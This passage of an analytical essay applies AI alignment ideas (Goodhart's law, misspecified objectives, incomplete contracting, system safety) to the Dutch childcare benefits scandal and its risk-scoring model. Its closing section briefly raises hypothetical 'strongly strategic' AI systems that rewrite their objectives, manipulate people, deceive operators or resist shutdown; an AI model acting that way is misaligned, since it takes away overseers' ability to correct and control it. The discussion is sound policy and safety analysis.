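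Even a simple formula can produce unequal selection without machine learning. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) examines a risk profile for student grants that adds points based on the student's age and distance from their parents, then multiplies the total by 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the higher levels and 1.0 for a university of applied sciences. A student with 70 points would therefore score 84, 77 or 70, and only the first score falls in the "very high risk" category, which starts at 80. An auditor can see this difference in the formula, but would have to follow the students after selection to find out what harm it did.

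Toeslagen already had human review. To protect the parent with €500 unpaid, a reviewer would have needed the authority to depart from the rule.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) warns that organisations use a "human in the loop" to shift blame onto workers who may be unable to prevent a failure. After an Uber test car struck and killed a cyclist in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver. The Dutch ministry's defence that staff made every decision is weak for the same reason, because those staff may have been unable to prevent the harm.

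Explanations would have helped some parents. Explaining the score could have exposed the nationality indicator years earlier, but explaining the decision would probably have helped more, because a parent who knew which document was missing could have sent it. An explanation would not have prevented a parent who really had left €500 unpaid from losing €18,000.

Toeslagen could also have switched the model off earlier. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024) studied 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms. In 24 cases, the owners had abandoned the algorithm. In Arkansas, a home care recipient asked the state to turn off an algorithm that had cut people's hours and to have humans assess them again. Dutch parents would have gained less from such a change, because human assessors applied the all-or-nothing rule before the model existed.

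### How far Goodhart's law explains the failure

Goodhart's law, which goes back to a remark by the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which pushing the measure too far does not help the real goal, from a strong form, in which it harms that goal.

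*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) models the relation between a goal *G* and a measure *M* as *M = G + ξ*, where *ξ* is the discrepancy between them. In this model, as one selects for ever higher values of *M*, the expected value of *G* may rise to its maximum (the benign form), stay below it (weak) or fall to its minimum (strong). The result depends on how common extreme discrepancies are and whether they occur together with low values of *G*.

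At Toeslagen they could occur together. The forger and the parent with €500 unpaid produce the same yield, but for the parent nearly all of it is discrepancy, and the harm to the family makes *G* strongly negative. Some cuts in childcare benefit were also far larger than the rest, but it is unknown whether the largest were wrongful more often. If they were, Toeslagen did more harm the more it pursued large amounts. Reassessing a random sample of small and large cuts would answer this.

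Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways in which a measure and a goal can come apart:

- Regressional: selecting the highest values of an imperfect measure also selects for error. The top of Toeslagen's list would have included many parents whose kind of file reviewers tended to misjudge.
- Extremal: a relationship that holds in ordinary cases breaks down in extreme ones. There is no clear evidence of this at Toeslagen.
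- Causal: an intervention changes the relationship between the measure and the goal. When Toeslagen stopped a benefit, the parent could fall behind with the nursery, and the unpaid bill then became a reason to reclaim the rest.
- Adversarial: people with other goals exploit the measure. In a well-known story about colonial India, people bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones. Toeslagen both made the decisions and counted the yield, so it had the opportunity, but there is no evidence that reviewers refused parents in order to raise the figure.

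Goodhart's law only partly explains the case, because it describes a useful measure that becomes unreliable when people are under pressure to improve it. Toeslagen's yield measure was flawed from the start because it counted wrongful refusals as gains. The department was also aiming for a fixed €25 million a year rather than the highest possible yield.

The model's main fault was its choice of label. The best-known example of this fault is an American model that used healthcare costs to estimate how ill patients were. As Kroll and colleagues explain, it underestimated the needs of Black patients because less money was spent on their care than on that of white patients with equivalent conditions. Toeslagen's labels had the additional problem of recording the department's own strict decisions.

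### Gaps in the law and who filled them

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's objective to a contract. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday may not mention hurricanes, but neither side meant it to apply if one destroys the crop. Nobody can write a contract that covers every situation, so people rely on laws and customs to fill the gaps. The objectives of AI systems are similarly incomplete, because designers cannot foresee everything and more precision takes more effort. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems that can use laws and norms to fill the gaps, as people do. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models.

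The Childcare Act had such a gap, because it did not settle how much parents should receive if they could prove only part of their costs. The Council of State filled it, as the theory would suggest, but chose the harsh reading. An AI system that faithfully followed the case law would have made the same mistake.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a mathematical model to show why leaving something out of an objective can do so much harm. In the model, a person cares about several things that compete for limited resources, but a robot's objective includes only some of them. If the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, everything left out ends up at its lowest possible level, because until then the robot can give it up for more of what its objective includes.

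Staff time at Toeslagen was a limited resource of this kind. Extra checks counted towards the yield and objections did not, so a department that cared only about the yield would have spent as little time on objections as the law allowed. In late 2018, Toeslagen postponed work on objections to free staff for extra checks. It never stopped handling them, partly because it had a legal duty to decide on them, which acts as the lower limit in the mathematical model.

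Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can do better by regularly updating the objective in response to the results. To do this, the person has to know what is getting worse. Ministers received reports on savings, while warnings about wrongful reclaims got stuck at Toeslagen or between the two ministries. In 2022 the Ministerie van Financiën concluded that evaluations of such a model should always include signals from citizens.

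Edelman and colleagues also blame slow correction, since regulation takes years while technology changes quickly. But the Dutch state could act quickly when it wanted to. The 2013 anti-fraud bill became law within four months, while the all-or-nothing rule stayed in place for almost five years after tax officials proposed softening it.

### Safety as a property of the whole department

System safety is a branch of engineering that studies how accidents arise from the interaction of machines, people and organisations. One of its pioneers, Nancy Leveson, argues that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies her work to AI and uses the childcare scandal as an example. He sets out four conditions for safe control, but assesses mainly the AI system against them. They are more informative when applied to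 Toeslagen as a whole:

- Goals and safety limits: ministers wanted less fraud, but no limit prevented staff from taking €18,000 over a €500 shortfall.
- Means to act: staff could not suspend payments in the computer system without revising the advance, which could create a debt.
- Observation: managers tracked the yield, but not how many refusals were wrong.
- A model of what is being controlled: planners estimated what the checks would save, but not what a refusal would do to a household.

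The evidence does not support Dobbe's further claim that AI systems played a central role in causing the harm, since most recognised victims apparently never had a childcare application selected by the model.

A system safety approach would set firm limits to prevent these failures. Toeslagen could have forbidden staff to cancel a benefit before the deadline in a reminder had passed, or to reclaim more than the part a parent could not account for. These limits would have protected parents no matter how Toeslagen had selected them or how accurate the model was.

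Kroll and colleagues describe disasters in which every component worked as intended. That description fits Toeslagen only partly, because the nationality indicator was discriminatory and some of the stops were unlawful. But even a perfect predictor would have been dangerous in combination with the rule.

Kroll and colleagues' account of warnings fits the Dutch case better. They argue that permission to raise a concern is not enough unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat it as decisive. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned that launching in cold weather raised the risk of failure. Palmen could write her 2017 memo, but nothing obliged Toeslagen's managers to follow her advice.

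### Did parliament get what it asked for?

There is evidence that Toeslagen did what its political masters wanted, which would undermine the diagnosis of a misspecified objective. The 2010 coalition agreement promised to reclaim money regardless of the size of the fraud, the cabinet had refused a hardship clause, and in 2014 the lower house voted against investigating how harsh the reclaims were.

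Parliament also accepted other intrusive measures, including SyRI, a separate system that combined data from several authorities to detect fraud. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021), the government largely ignored criticism from the data protection authority and the Council of State, and parliament adopted the legislation without debate. Such measures therefore met little resistance, but the vote is little evidence that members had considered what the system could do to innocent people.

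There may also have been no precise goal to depart from. Narayanan cites a 1959 paper by Charles Lindblom, who argued that administrators find out what they value by choosing between specific policies, rather than agreeing on their values first and then looking for a policy to match.

By that standard, the best evidence of what politicians wanted is how they responded to specific cases. The lower house wanted to spare parents who had acted in good faith, while Kamp and the officials at Social Affairs took a harder line.

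Politicians clearly wanted to be harsh on fraudsters, and many accepted some harm to others. But when Weekers and Wiebes each considered the all-or-nothing rule in a specific case, both preferred to collect only the unpaid contribution. The objective was therefore misspecified in its treatment of honest parents, but much less clearly so for fraudsters.

An objective can also be misspecified because it differs from what its principals *should* have wanted. This claim is harder to test, since anyone who dislikes a policy can make it. Testing it requires an independent standard, such as the proportionality test that the Council of State adopted in 2019.

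### Discrimination and unlawfulness

"Misspecified objective" may sound like a technical name for discrimination or unlawful government. The legal terms have an important advantage, because a parent can complain about discrimination and the data protection authority can impose a fine for it, while nobody can claim compensation for a misspecified objective.

Discrimination explains why some groups faced losses much more often, but not why the losses were so large. Any account of the scandal that leaves it out is incomplete. The law may also cover more than nationality and origin. Weerts and colleagues note that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights lists more protected characteristics than the equal treatment directives, including social origin and property.

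At the time, whether the all-or-nothing rule was lawful would have been a poor guide to whether it was harmful. The highest court upheld the rule until October 2019, so an official who checked only its lawfulness would have approved it even though it was ruining people. A system can also be unlawful when its goal is reasonable. In the SyRI case in 2020, a court in The Hague accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate purpose but ruled the legislation unlawful because it did not strike a fair balance with the right to privacy.

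### What carries over to advanced AI

The strongest reason to doubt the comparison with advanced AI is that Toeslagen's model only calculated scores. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss possible "strongly strategic" systems that rewrite their own objectives or manipulate people. Toeslagen's model could do neither, and Toeslagen ended the monthly selection simply by no longer running it. The scandal is therefore no evidence that an advanced system would deceive its operators or resist being shut down.

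Kroll and colleagues reject concerns about hypothetical future AI, especially when those concerns draw attention away from existing systems. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, criticises AI safety research for confusing safety with the reliability of models. The perfect predictor supports his criticism, but the scandal is no evidence that future machines will never pursue harmful objectives of their own, because people set and enforced the harmful rule.

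The comparison holds for AI systems that carry out an organisation's objective, and greater ability could make the harm worse. Toeslagen's staff reviewed fewer than 1% of households a year because the model had selected them. A capable AI agent could read the contracts and invoices of all 583,000 households, write the letters and calculate the reclaims. The model's scores averaged 0.05, and if 5% of households really had an error in their application, the agent would find about 29,000 a year. That is nearly ten times as many as the reviewers corrected among the model's selections. Finding these errors could prevent thousands of large debts under a proportionate rule, but could create them under the all-or-nothing rule.

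*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) discusses research on limiting how strongly a system optimises a flawed objective. Toeslagen had such a limit by accident, because it had too few reviewers.

A capable AI system might notice that a €500 shortfall does not justify taking €18,000, and report the problem. Officials noticed it too, and told ministers in 2013 and 2014. The system's report would make a difference only if someone with the power to change the rule were obliged to act on such reports.
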